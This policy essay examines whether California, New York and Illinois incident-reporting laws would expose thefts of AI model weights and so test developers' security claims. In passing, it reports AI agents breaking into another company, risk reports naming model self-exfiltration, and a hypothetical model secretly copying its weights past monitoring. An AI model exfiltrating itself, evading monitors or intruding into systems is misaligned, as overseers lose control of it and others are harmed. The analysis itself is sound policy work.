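# Mandatory Breach and Incident Reporting as a Test of AI Companies' Security Claims

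## What AI companies claim about protecting model weights, and how an incident could test the claim

Mandatory incident reporting is a legal duty to notify a public authority when something has gone wrong. California, New York and the European Union have written such duties for the companies that train the most capable AI models. These companies also publish statements about their security, particularly how well they guard their trained models against theft. Almost nobody outside the companies can inspect the safeguards. A break-in is one of the few occasions when outsiders could check such a statement against a real event, provided they get usable information about it.

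### What there is to steal

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model's outputs become useful. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, similarly defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how a model turns inputs into outputs (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA's database of AI legislation). The largest models' weights fill several terabytes, which is a lot to move over a network but would fit on a few ordinary hard drives.

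Anyone who has a model's weights and suitable chips can run the model without its developer. For this reason, *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research institute RAND, focuses on defending the weights. They are the product of the money spent on data, algorithms and computing power, and RAND describes them as the "crown jewels" of a developer's work.

Exfiltration means copying data out of a system without permission. When weights are exfiltrated, the developer still has its own file, so nothing is visibly missing. The damage is hard to undo because the copy runs on the thief's machines without contacting the developer, which has no way to cancel it as it would a stolen password. A thief can reuse the model, train it further or sell access to it at negligible marginal cost, according to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of AI chips. Safeguards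 don't help much after a theft. Filters that run on the developer's servers don't travel with the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also describes the risk that a thief could remove the restrictions built into the weights and distribute an unrestricted version.

Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises the RAND study that the security company's chief executive co-wrote. It lists 38 distinct ways to attack and a range of attackers from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. The study matches these threats with five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, says roughly that a developer at SL1 can fend off amateurs, one at SL3 can deal with cybercrime syndicates or insiders, and SL5 is for a company that a state's hackers have made their priority target.

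Insiders are hard to fit into any such scale because some employees need access to the weights to do their jobs. The model itself could also be an insider, a possibility that ordinary computer security never had to consider. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation", in which a model copies its weights out and keeps running elsewhere, among the ways a model with goals of its own could cause a catastrophe. The company repeated the item in August and rated the overall risk from misaligned models as low. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was unconvinced that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from copying itself out.

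### What the companies claim

Here, a security claim is a developer's public statement about how it protects its model weights or which attackers it protects them from. The distinction matters a good deal after an incident.

Anthropic's claim is of the second kind. In the February report, Anthropic says that it has built a programme to protect the weights of its stronger models against "most non-state attackers", including cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It says it does not expect to stop three kinds of attacker, which it treats as out of scope: state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The report then lists ten controls. One limits how fast data can leave sensitive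 systems, another requires a second employee to approve access to the weights, and a third requires users of privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour.

Anthropic kept the same scope for its security claim in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's commentary, relays the company's view that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, can yet defend against state attackers who use novel methods. Anthropic also expects protecting weights to get harder, partly because it is adding computing sites whose security varies. In addition, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive as developers close off legitimate ways to extract a model's abilities.

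In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons risk in question comes from large numbers of people getting unguarded access, which a trick for bypassing the safeguards would provide more readily than a theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. Because of the change, a theft by a trusted engineer acting alone would not have counted against the claim in June 2025, though it arguably would have in April.

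OpenAI makes a claim of the first kind. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on May 28, explains how the company's practices fit California's law and the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code through which developers can show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The framework says that OpenAI protects unreleased weights with encryption, continuous monitoring and access controls, including approval by several people and detailed logs. It does not say which attackers these measures should defeat, so the list of measures could still be accurate after a theft. But a theft would show that the measures had failed on that occasion, and would cast doubt on OpenAI's statement that independent assessments validate their effectiveness.

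Anthropic's version is easier to test, but because it is a claim about "most" attackers, one gang getting through would not refute it. An outsider would want to know how ordinary the gang was. A break-in that used a purchased password and a known software flaw would be much stronger evidence against the claim than one that used a chain of previously unknown flaws.

These statements have some legal force. SB 53 requires large frontier developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. It also forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow the framework, with an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith. Anthropic has a separate framework for complying with the law, which covers weight protection and incident response.

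### Why outsiders cannot simply look

Companies have a real reason to keep the details of their defences secret, since a thief could use them. SB 53 therefore lets developers redact passages to protect their cybersecurity or trade secrets, as long as they keep the full text for five years and, as far as secrecy allows, describe and justify what they removed. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten listed controls without identifying the six, so readers cannot fully rely on any particular control.

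The LessWrong post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic's promise of robustness against corporate espionage teams must cover teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose data centres run Claude. The critic thought Anthropic was unlikely to withstand an attempt by a company in that position, and was therefore probably breaking its own policy. Anthropic's side replied in the comments that the protections extend to every cloud environment, but would not discuss specific partnerships. The critic agreed that Anthropic would be complying if the cloud providers really could not extract the weights. Both sides behaved reasonably, but the exchange brought outside readers no closer to knowing who was right.

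Estimates of the industry's overall security level have the same weakness. *Security* puts most frontier developers between SL2 and SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4, but the speaker warns that this is a personal estimate because nobody has stated the figures publicly. Anthropic recommends that the industry reach roughly SL4 once models can replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, but it does not commit to reaching that level alone.

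Outsiders can still check some things before an incident. OpenAI lists penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in, along with vulnerability scans, certification under the security standard ISO 27001, and SOC 2 audits, in which an accounting firm examines whether a company's controls worked over a period. These are useful, but ISO 27001 and SOC 2 serve companies of every kind, and passing them does not show the public whether a capable gang could steal a multi-terabyte model. Anthropic commissions a roughly yearly outside review of its policy, which covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". It also has a procedure for outside experts to read its risk reports nearly unredacted and publish their opinion, which is closer to a real inspection. The policy requires this only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold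 for automated AI research. The trust that helps oversee Anthropic can also ask for such a review, but thezvi notes that it did not do so for the August report.

An incident tests the claim after the fact. In one respect it is a better test than one the company arranges, because the company does not choose the attacker, agree the rules or set the dates. But the test happens only when somebody attacks, and if the company fails it, the weights have already been stolen.

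### From a break-in to a tested claim

A company can report an incident to an authority or disclose it to the public. SB 53 mostly requires reports. In the text that AGORA reproduces, developers send these reports to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and they are exempt from the state's public-records law. Cal OES may pass a report on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 2027 it must also produce a yearly summary, but the summary will be anonymised and aggregated, so a company could comply fully with the law without the public learning anything about its security.

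A company may also publish something that no law required it to report, as Anthropic does with some of the mishaps in its risk reports. thezvi found the August edition moderately reassuring, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". All voluntary disclosure requires that assumption, and a legal duty to report is supposed to remove the need for it.

How far a duty does remove it depends on a chain of five links:

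1. An intrusion happens.
2. The company detects it.
3. The law's trigger, meaning the condition that turns an event into a reportable one, covers it.
4. The company reports it.
5. Someone able to judge the incident learns enough about it to compare it with the claim.

If any step in this chain is missing, including the initial attack, the claim remains untested. A year without attacks gives outsiders little evidence of how well the weights are protected, and they can't distinguish it from a year of thefts that nobody noticed.

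The company itself handles almost every step between detecting an incident and reporting it. In OpenAI's framework, a possible incident comes to light through automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff assess and investigate it, the company analyses whether it meets the legal criteria, and if it does, the company sends the information to the authorities. The procedure looks sensible, but it means that the company does most of the testing of its own security claim. Companies began publishing such procedures fairly recently. In a November 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

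The last step in testing a claim depends heavily on what the authority asks for. California's form requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. Companies that sign the EU's code must report considerably more, including the chain of events and a root cause analysis.

A theft of model weights can easily go unreported, leaving a company's security claim untested. In an invented case, a company called Halden announces that criminal groups cannot steal its weights. A gang then buys a contractor's password and copies out a two-terabyte model over nine weeks, at an average of under 400 kilobytes a second, which is too slow to trigger Halden's alarm. If no one at Halden studies the logs, the theft goes undiscovered and the company has no reason to withdraw its claim.

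Suppose an engineer does notice. Halden's lawyers find that California's definition covers stolen weights only if death or bodily injury results. Nobody has been harmed, so they file nothing. Under a broader law they would have to file, though they might keep quiet and hope nobody finds out. Or they might file promptly, reporting that an unauthorised party accessed model files and that Halden has contained the problem. The official reading this report cannot tell whether the intruder was a gang, which Halden had promised to stop, or a foreign intelligence service, which it had not promised to stop. To judge whether Halden's claim was true, the official would have to learn about the gang, the password and the nine weeks.

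## Three views of what mandatory reporting can show

People who study and write AI laws disagree about how officials should get such facts from companies. Some want companies to report security failures before the failures cause harm. Others want a narrow duty, so that officials receive few reports, all about serious events. A third group thinks that a company's own report verifies nothing until an independent auditor or investigator has checked it.

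California legislators narrowed SB 53 in 2025 to meet opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on the bill. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also limited some categories of "critical safety incident", which developers must report, to cases in which harm actually results. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed it. The debate since then has been roughly about these two changes.

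### Reporting failures before they cause harm

OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, in the summer of 2026. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) doubted that the laws of California, New York and Illinois required OpenAI to report the incident. All three laws define a critical safety incident in the same words, and three of the definition's four categories apply only after actual harm has occurred. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, and applies only if the event "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

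Arnold and Llerena object that nobody can apply such conditions on the day of discovery. When an engineer finds a strange transfer in the logs, the company may know little more than that somebody copied a model file. It could take months to establish whether the thief was a gang or a government, whether the thief has the chips to run the model, and what the thief wants it for. If the duty to report depends on those answers, the company has to finish its investigation before it reports anything. If it then concludes that the event does not meet the conditions, it files nothing, and no official sees the facts behind that conclusion. In their view, "The purpose of incident reporting is to produce that information", so a report should come first and a judgement of severity should follow from it.

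They would therefore require companies to report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, including evidence that a company's security failed. A company would have to report model theft even if no harm had followed.

Stolen weights fit this argument unusually well. Any injury would come later and somewhere else, and the developer might never connect it with the theft. Harm is also a poor measure of how good the defences were, because it depends on what the thief does with the weights. A security claim is about whether a thief could get in, so a reporting trigger that depends on injury would miss relevant failures, such as a careless company losing its weights to a thief who does nothing with them.

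The same reasoning extends to near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts them as incidents and lists the evaluation of safety measures among the uses of incident reports. An intruder might reach the servers that hold the weights and then give up because a limit on outgoing data makes copying too slow. A report of that attempt would count in the company's favour, so a duty to report near misses can produce evidence for a security claim as well as against it.

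Zaheed Kara's September 2026 policy brief for GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, recommends that reporting duties cover near misses and incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. The public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies themselves and the companies that their agents had breached, although several jurisdictions already had reporting duties. Kara infers from this that the duties have important gaps.

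Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember behind the state's RAISE Act, included incident disclosure in the first memo on the bill. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the memo asked AI developers to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and "disclose major security incidents". In Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, Bores based the case for the bill on cybersecurity, where New York's attorney general has won settlements and lawsuits against companies that fell below the state's minimum standards. Bores argued that companies know their own best practices better than regulators do, but that without enforcement they race to the bottom.

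The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 came close to what Arnold and Llerena want. The security association ASIS International gave the theft of a dangerous model as an example of what companies would have to disclose. According to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, the reporting requirement covered events that showed an increased risk of harm and gave companies 72 hours to report them. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that replaced much of the bill with text from California's law. The final law keeps the 72-hour deadline but uses California's definition of an incident.

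Requiring companies to report more incidents would not help much if the reports contained as little as they do now. Arnold and Llerena want reports to include details such as how the company detected the breach, how long detection took, whether earlier incidents should have warned it, and whether it had adequately secured the environment. This information would be direct evidence about a company's security claims. To limit the burden, they suggest a company could send a simple notice while still dealing with the incident and a full account afterwards.

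### Keeping the duty narrow

Defenders of the current law argue from its purpose. Cal OES concluded that the Hugging Face break-in fell below SB 53's threshold. A spokesperson for the office told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable" (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

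This view has some merit, because an AI developer is also an ordinary company, with phishing emails, lost laptops and misconfigured servers, while SB 53 is about catastrophes. The law defines these as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Its defenders argue that the state needs to hear about the most serious events quickly. They do not generally promise that the reports will verify how well a company guards its model weights, and they think the state can learn about security in other ways or leave it to the companies.

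Some experts also support keeping reporting requirements narrow. After vetoing a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended starting with "a tightly defined set of harms" and revising the criteria as reports come in. It warned that reporting systems in other fields had sometimes defined incidents too broadly, which risks "drowning signal in noise".

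If five developers each filed two reports a week about stolen passwords and exposed servers, Cal OES would receive more than 500 a year, and the one that mentioned an unusual transfer from a storage server might look much like the rest. Arnold and Llerena's short first notice saves the company work but makes this problem worse, because an official has less information when deciding which notices to pursue.

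Reviewing the reports also costs money. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, will spend billions of dollars over ten years administering and reviewing mandatory incident reports, although they think the benefits probably far exceed this. SB 53's incident duty costs companies little, because they report only when something happens and the form is short. The industry's complaints in 2025 were about the bill as a whole. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that opponents told Senator Scott Wiener's office the bill would create needless paperwork, expose trade secrets and lead to a patchwork of state laws. Those complaints would be stronger against a duty to report the root cause and timeline of every intrusion.

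The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, worries instead that companies will comply and nobody will learn anything. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, it praises SB 53 for building rules around "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms" and for leaving developers room to experiment. But it fears that a duty separate from incident reporting, under which large developers send the state quarterly summaries of their risk assessments even when nothing has changed, could become "bureaucratic sludge that buries insights into true risks". Routine incident reports could have the same effect. Reason judges the law by the value of the information it produces, which is nearly the same test Arnold and Llerena use, but they disagree about whether a wider duty would produce more valuable information.

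The remaining argument is that a narrow law can be expanded later. "SB 53 was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs," Newsom's spokesperson Tara Gallegos told Mission Local. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, likewise told legislators on August 10, 2026, that the office was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with the legislature if they needed to change (CalMatters hearing transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). A state that starts with a narrow law can read the first reports before deciding what else to require, and it avoids burdening companies with rules for dangers that never arise.

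The built-in review is more limited than this suggests. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology recommends annual updates to the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. It is not asked to review the definition of a critical safety incident, so the legislature would have to widen that definition without a recommendation. New York gave its regulator more freedom, since the Department of Financial Services may consider additional reporting requirements when it writes the RAISE Act's regulations. Learning from early reports also depends on companies filing them. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether any reports had come in through the state's portal. Snow replied that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their incidents, but gave no number.

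### Checking reports from outside

Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She called this the primary problem. The secondary one, she said, was that the law's harm thresholds left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn about a serious cyberattack.

Widening the trigger would not settle that, because the company would still write its own report, and an official who cannot see the logs cannot tell an accurate report from a flattering one. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement must rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, so the group expects it only in "fairly egregious cases".

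Some of those channels are narrow. SB 53's whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and the 2025 amendments removed contractors from it. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is not much for the largest developers. A company that wants to keep a theft quiet might well risk the penalty. Bommasani and colleagues note some evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting in other fields, such as the reporting of vaccine reactions, even though the people who must report those are not usually hiding a failure of their own.

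The argument applies even to an honest company, which can still miss a theft. Bommasani and colleagues observe that developers can disclose only what they know. An auditor who could read the access logs and test the alarms might find the theft, or at least find that the company would have missed one. Bommasani and colleagues also say it is unclear whether leading developers have adopted several recommended protections for model weights, including insider threat detection. An auditor could check this without waiting for a break-in.

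It matters who chooses the auditor and sets the terms. Bommasani and colleagues distinguish contractors, whom the developer hires, from third parties with no commercial or contractual ties to it. OpenAI's John Lindsay told the August hearing that the company did not want to "mark our own homework" and had brought in outside organisations. But the researchers who examined the Hugging Face incident agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to investigate how effective the relevant safeguards were. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, the advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, thought the researchers did a good job within those limits. But he told Mission Local that their report barely touched on OpenAI's organisational failures, and that what the company knew and when remained an open question. Calvin regrets the veto of SB 1047 partly because the bill would have started work on mandatory audits.

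Legislators have since moved in this direction. In 2026, Illinois passed the first American law to require third-party safety auditors, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. In September, Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing, one of them Bauer-Kahan's. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the new laws set criteria for independent verification organisations and require the state to establish a register of auditors by 2029. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was building its own regime while national and international standards were still being developed.

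Auditing also has gaps. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* describes a version of Bauer-Kahan's bill in which the auditor gives the results to the audited company, which may not help outsiders much. Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that SB 53 sets no minimum for what a company must promise. A developer could publish a policy of doing almost nothing about a risk, and an auditor could truthfully confirm that the developer had followed it.

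### The factual questions behind the disagreement

People do not divide neatly among these positions. Kara wants independent investigations of serious incidents as well as wider reporting, and Arnold and Llerena see a role for auditors. Bores's memo asked for outside review of safety plans, which New York's legislators removed before they passed the bill. But the three arguments rest on different expectations about what companies, courts and officials do, and evidence bears on most of them:

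- Do the laws of California, New York and Illinois really leave out a theft of weights that injures nobody? The case for a wider trigger assumes so.
- Does the EU already require such a report? If it does, the largest developers may have to write one whatever American states decide.
- Would older laws on data breaches, securities or critical infrastructure force the theft into the open? A narrow AI law is easier to defend if they would.
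- Would the company notice that someone had copied its weights? If it would not, an auditor's access becomes worth much more.
- Do companies disclose the intrusions they know about? OpenAI's 2023 break-in is one case, and the treatment of companies and executives who hid breaches shows what concealment can cost.
- Do criminal cases and lawsuits bring out details that a company would leave out of its own report?
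- When AI companies had serious incidents in 2026, did the public learn about them because of the reporting laws or by some other route?
- How far should a report, or a year without one, change an outsider's estimate of a company's security?
- Would wider duties give officials better evidence, or mostly more to read?

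## Do American state laws require a report when weights are stolen?

In most cases, state laws do not require a report when weights are stolen. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws that take effect on January 1, 2027, copy its definition of a reportable incident. Under all three, a developer has to report stolen weights only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". Legislators in California and New York first wrote broader definitions, under which a theft could be reportable before anyone was hurt, but dropped them during negotiations.

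### One theft and California's four kinds of incident

Suppose a foreign intelligence service recruits an engineer at Halden, the invented company that lost its weights to a gang in the earlier example. The engineer copies the weights of Halden's best model and hands them over. A month later, Halden's security team works out what happened. As far as anyone knows, the theft has hurt nobody. The text of SB 53 that AGORA reproduces lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and Halden has to report the theft to the state only if it fits at least one of them.

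The most relevant category is the one for model weights, which covers unauthorised access, modification and exfiltration, but only if someone is hurt. The engineer clearly exfiltrated the weights, but nobody has been hurt, so the theft falls outside the category, as the gang's did.

The theft could fall into this category later. Suppose the intelligence service uses the model two years on to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The theft has then resulted in a death, at least on a generous reading of "results in", which SB 53 does not define. But Halden would have nothing to report until it found out that the attackers used a model and that the model was its own. Property damage would not be enough, even if a thief used the weights to empty thousands of bank accounts.

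A large enough loss might bring it into another, which covers harm on SB 53's catastrophic scale (more than 50 casualties, or more than $1 billion in damage or losses). The harm must also come from an incident in which a frontier model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
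- evades the control of its developer or user.

A determined lawyer could argue that the theft meets SB 53's $1 billion threshold. The act counts intangible property, and the weights of a leading model may well be worth more than that. But Halden still has its own copy, so it is debatable whether it has lost any property, and the act excludes a fall in the value of a company's shares. Even if the theft met the threshold, the argument would face the problem that a human stole the weights and the model did nothing. It would be stronger if the spies had sent an AI agent to break in unsupervised, because the act lists unsupervised cyberattacks.

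SB 53 also covers "loss of control" of a frontier model, but this category again requires death or bodily injury, so it doesn't help Halden's lawyers to argue that the theft qualifies. The law doesn't define the phrase, though Halden has plainly lost control of the stolen copy in the ordinary sense.

The remaining category, for deceptive models, is the only one that requires no harm. The deception must target the developer's controls or monitoring, happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The Halden theft doesn't fit this category because any deception was by the engineer, not the model. If the model had copied its own weights to an outside server and hidden the transfer from Halden's monitoring, Halden might well have had to report it. California may therefore receive a report when a model smuggles out its own weights, but not when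 a foreign government obtains the same weights through a theft like Halden's.

Halden therefore does not have to report the spy to the state. Cal OES decided that the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face fell below the threshold, and it has given no sign that it reads the definition more broadly. The act's whistleblower chapter has a wider definition, which also counts a theft of weights as a critical safety incident if it causes damage to or loss of property, but the reporting duty does not use that definition.

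### Deadlines, contents and secrecy

If someone died because of the theft, Halden would have 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to Cal OES. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, a company must notify a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and a theft is not one until it has hurt somebody, even though the rule seems made for dangerous thefts. If Halden learned that the thieves were about to use its model in a first attack, neither deadline would apply on a literal reading. The legislature's own staff seem to have expected the law to cover more. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave an example in its September 2025 analysis, in which developers would have to tell law enforcement immediately if they discovered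 that a model had helped to develop a bioweapon. But an unreleased bioweapon has not yet caused harm, so it would probably not qualify under the definition in the same document.

The report can be very short, since California's form calls for little more than the date and a brief description. Halden would not have to say how the engineer got past the access controls or how long the theft went unnoticed. It could file an amended report if it learned more, but it would not have to, so the state's only account of the theft could be a paragraph written on the fifteenth day.

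Halden could voluntarily tell the state about the spy, but the state might not be able to keep the information confidential. The exemption from California's public-records law covers reports of critical safety incidents, and a theft that injures nobody does not count as one. Cal OES's web page for the reporting portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, likewise offers confidential submission only for critical safety incidents and the periodic summaries of risks from internal use. Other exemptions in the public-records law might protect a voluntary account of a theft, but a cautious lawyer would want to be sure of that before sending one.

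Cal OES's anonymised yearly summaries, due from January 2027, must also leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. Only a handful of companies train models this large, so even an anonymous description of a theft could identify the developer, which gives the office a reason to stay vague. The summaries also cover only critical safety incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. Halden's theft would not be counted, and a summary that mentions no stolen weights would not rule out thefts in which nobody was hurt.

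Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the law sets no penalty if they fail to do so. Their weights could still be worth stealing, because a company counts as a frontier developer only if it uses more than 10^26 operations in training.

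### Using the company's own statements

The state could also act on the theft if Halden had not followed its own published security practices. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework, including the practices it describes for securing unreleased weights. The maximum penalty for failing to do so is the same $1 million, and it applies whether or not the theft leads to an injury.

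Suppose Halden promised in its framework that two employees would approve every access to the weights, but the engineer got in alone. Halden would have violated its framework, and therefore SB 53, but it would have no duty to report the resulting theft. If Halden had promised only "appropriate access controls", there might be no violation at all, because SB 53 requires companies to describe their approach to weight security but doesn't set a standard for it.

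The ban on misleading statements could also matter. It covers what large developers say about following their frameworks, and what any frontier developer says about catastrophic risk and how it manages that risk. If Halden learned of the theft in March and announced in April that its framework had kept its weights safe from every attacker, it could hardly claim to have spoken in good faith. Saying nothing would be safer, because California's ban mentions only statements. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the RAISE Act as Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it that March, would also have prohibited misleading omissions in the documents it required, but New York has since adopted California's wording.

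A theft might also lead to a public change in Halden's framework. If Halden tightened its security afterwards and this amounted to a material modification, it would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Even with redactions, an attentive reader would see that something had changed.

These duties are in some ways a better test of a security claim than the incident report, because enforcing them means comparing what a company did with what it said. But the attorney general first has to learn of the theft, and Halden does not have to disclose it.

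### How the injury condition entered the laws

Under earlier bills, developers could have had to report a theft of weights before it caused any harm. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to tell the attorney general within 72 hours if weights were stolen, escaped or were accessed without authorisation, provided the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

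Gounardes's bill in New York had nearly the same trigger. It covered "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of model weights, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages. *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, gives the same list for the version the legislature passed in June 2025. According to Willkie (2025), another law firm, companies would have reported to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services.

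Under that wording, Halden would probably have had to report the spy. A foreign government that holds a leading model and can strip out its safeguards looks like an increased risk of critical harm. Halden could reply that the model was too weak to help anyone kill 100 people, and the words "demonstrable evidence" would give that argument some support. But the argument would be about what the model can do, so Halden could check its own test results on the day it discovered the theft, without waiting to see what the thief did.

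In July 2025, SB 53 was broader than either of these bills. *SB 53* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), an analysis for a hearing on July 16, describes a version that required companies to report any unauthorised access to a foundation model's weights, and any modification or exfiltration of them, even without an injury or evidence of risk. Halden would have had 15 days to report the spy to the attorney general. Read literally, the bill would also have required it to report an employee who opened the weights out of curiosity without authorisation, so the drafters had good reason to narrow the trigger, and New York's risk test was one way to do that.

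They chose injury instead. The condition appears in the September 5 text, which also limited the weights category to frontier models, removed property damage from the loss-of-control category, and made deception by a model reportable only if it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. In its September analysis, the committee attributed the change to opponents' concerns but did not say which opponents had objected to the old trigger or why an injury was the right test.

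The analysis quotes a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected that a company might not know all the facts about an incident within 15 days. They said they had made the same point in July. The legislature could have addressed this objection by extending the deadline, or by requiring a short first notice and a fuller account later. The injury condition addresses it only by reducing the number of incidents a company has to investigate.

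Even after the change, the committee described the reporting system as a way to identify and address potential harms before they became catastrophes. That description fits the July text better than the amended one. The committee also compared SB 53 with RAISE and found similar definitions of critical incidents but significantly different deadlines. By then, the bills also differed on whether Halden would have to report its spy.

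New York took the injury condition from California. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that Governor Hochul opened negotiations with a proposal nearly identical to SB 53. According to MultiState, she threatened to veto the bill unless legislators agreed to replace its text. Legislators won back the 72-hour deadline, a duty to report on reasonable belief, and a new oversight office, but not the theft trigger. The City & State article mentions a threshold based on computing cost instead of revenue and a ban on releasing unsafe models among the sponsors' main losses, but it does not mention stolen weights. The rewrite was largely meant to bring New York into line with California, which supports sharing a definition but does not show that this definition is better than another.

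Hochul signed the June version in December 2025, a week after President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Legislators had agreed to rewrite the law in the new year, and Hochul signed the rewritten text on March 27, 2026, as the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. The June version was due to take effect 90 days after it became law. Counting from December 19, that was March 19, so the broader trigger may have been in effect for eight days.

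| Text | When a theft of weights counts | Deadline | Must Halden report the spy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | If it demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | 72 hours | Probably |
| RAISE, passed June 2025 | If it gives demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm | 72 hours | Probably |
| SB 53, text of July 8, 2025 | Always | 15 days | Yes |
| SB 53, text of September 5, 2025, and as enacted | If it results in death or bodily injury | 15 days | No |
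| RAISE, as amended March 2026 | If it results in death or bodily injury | 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315, signed July 2026 | If it results in death or bodily injury | 72 hours | No |

California still had the September definition on August 10, 2026, when Cal OES told legislators it was evaluating the thresholds. The two AI auditing laws Newsom signed the following month concern the auditors.

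### New York and Illinois from January 2027

New York will receive its reports sooner than California does. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after it determines that one has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so. The 72 hours do not start if nobody has been hurt. If someone died in an attack that seemed to involve Halden's stolen model, Halden could not wait to prove the connection before reporting.

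Incident reports will go to a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services. They must contain the same items as in California, and New York likewise exempts them from its freedom-of-information law. Large developers will fund the office and must file a statement naming their owners and contacts before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The maximum penalties, which apply only to large developers as in California, are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. They were $10 million and $30 million before the amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

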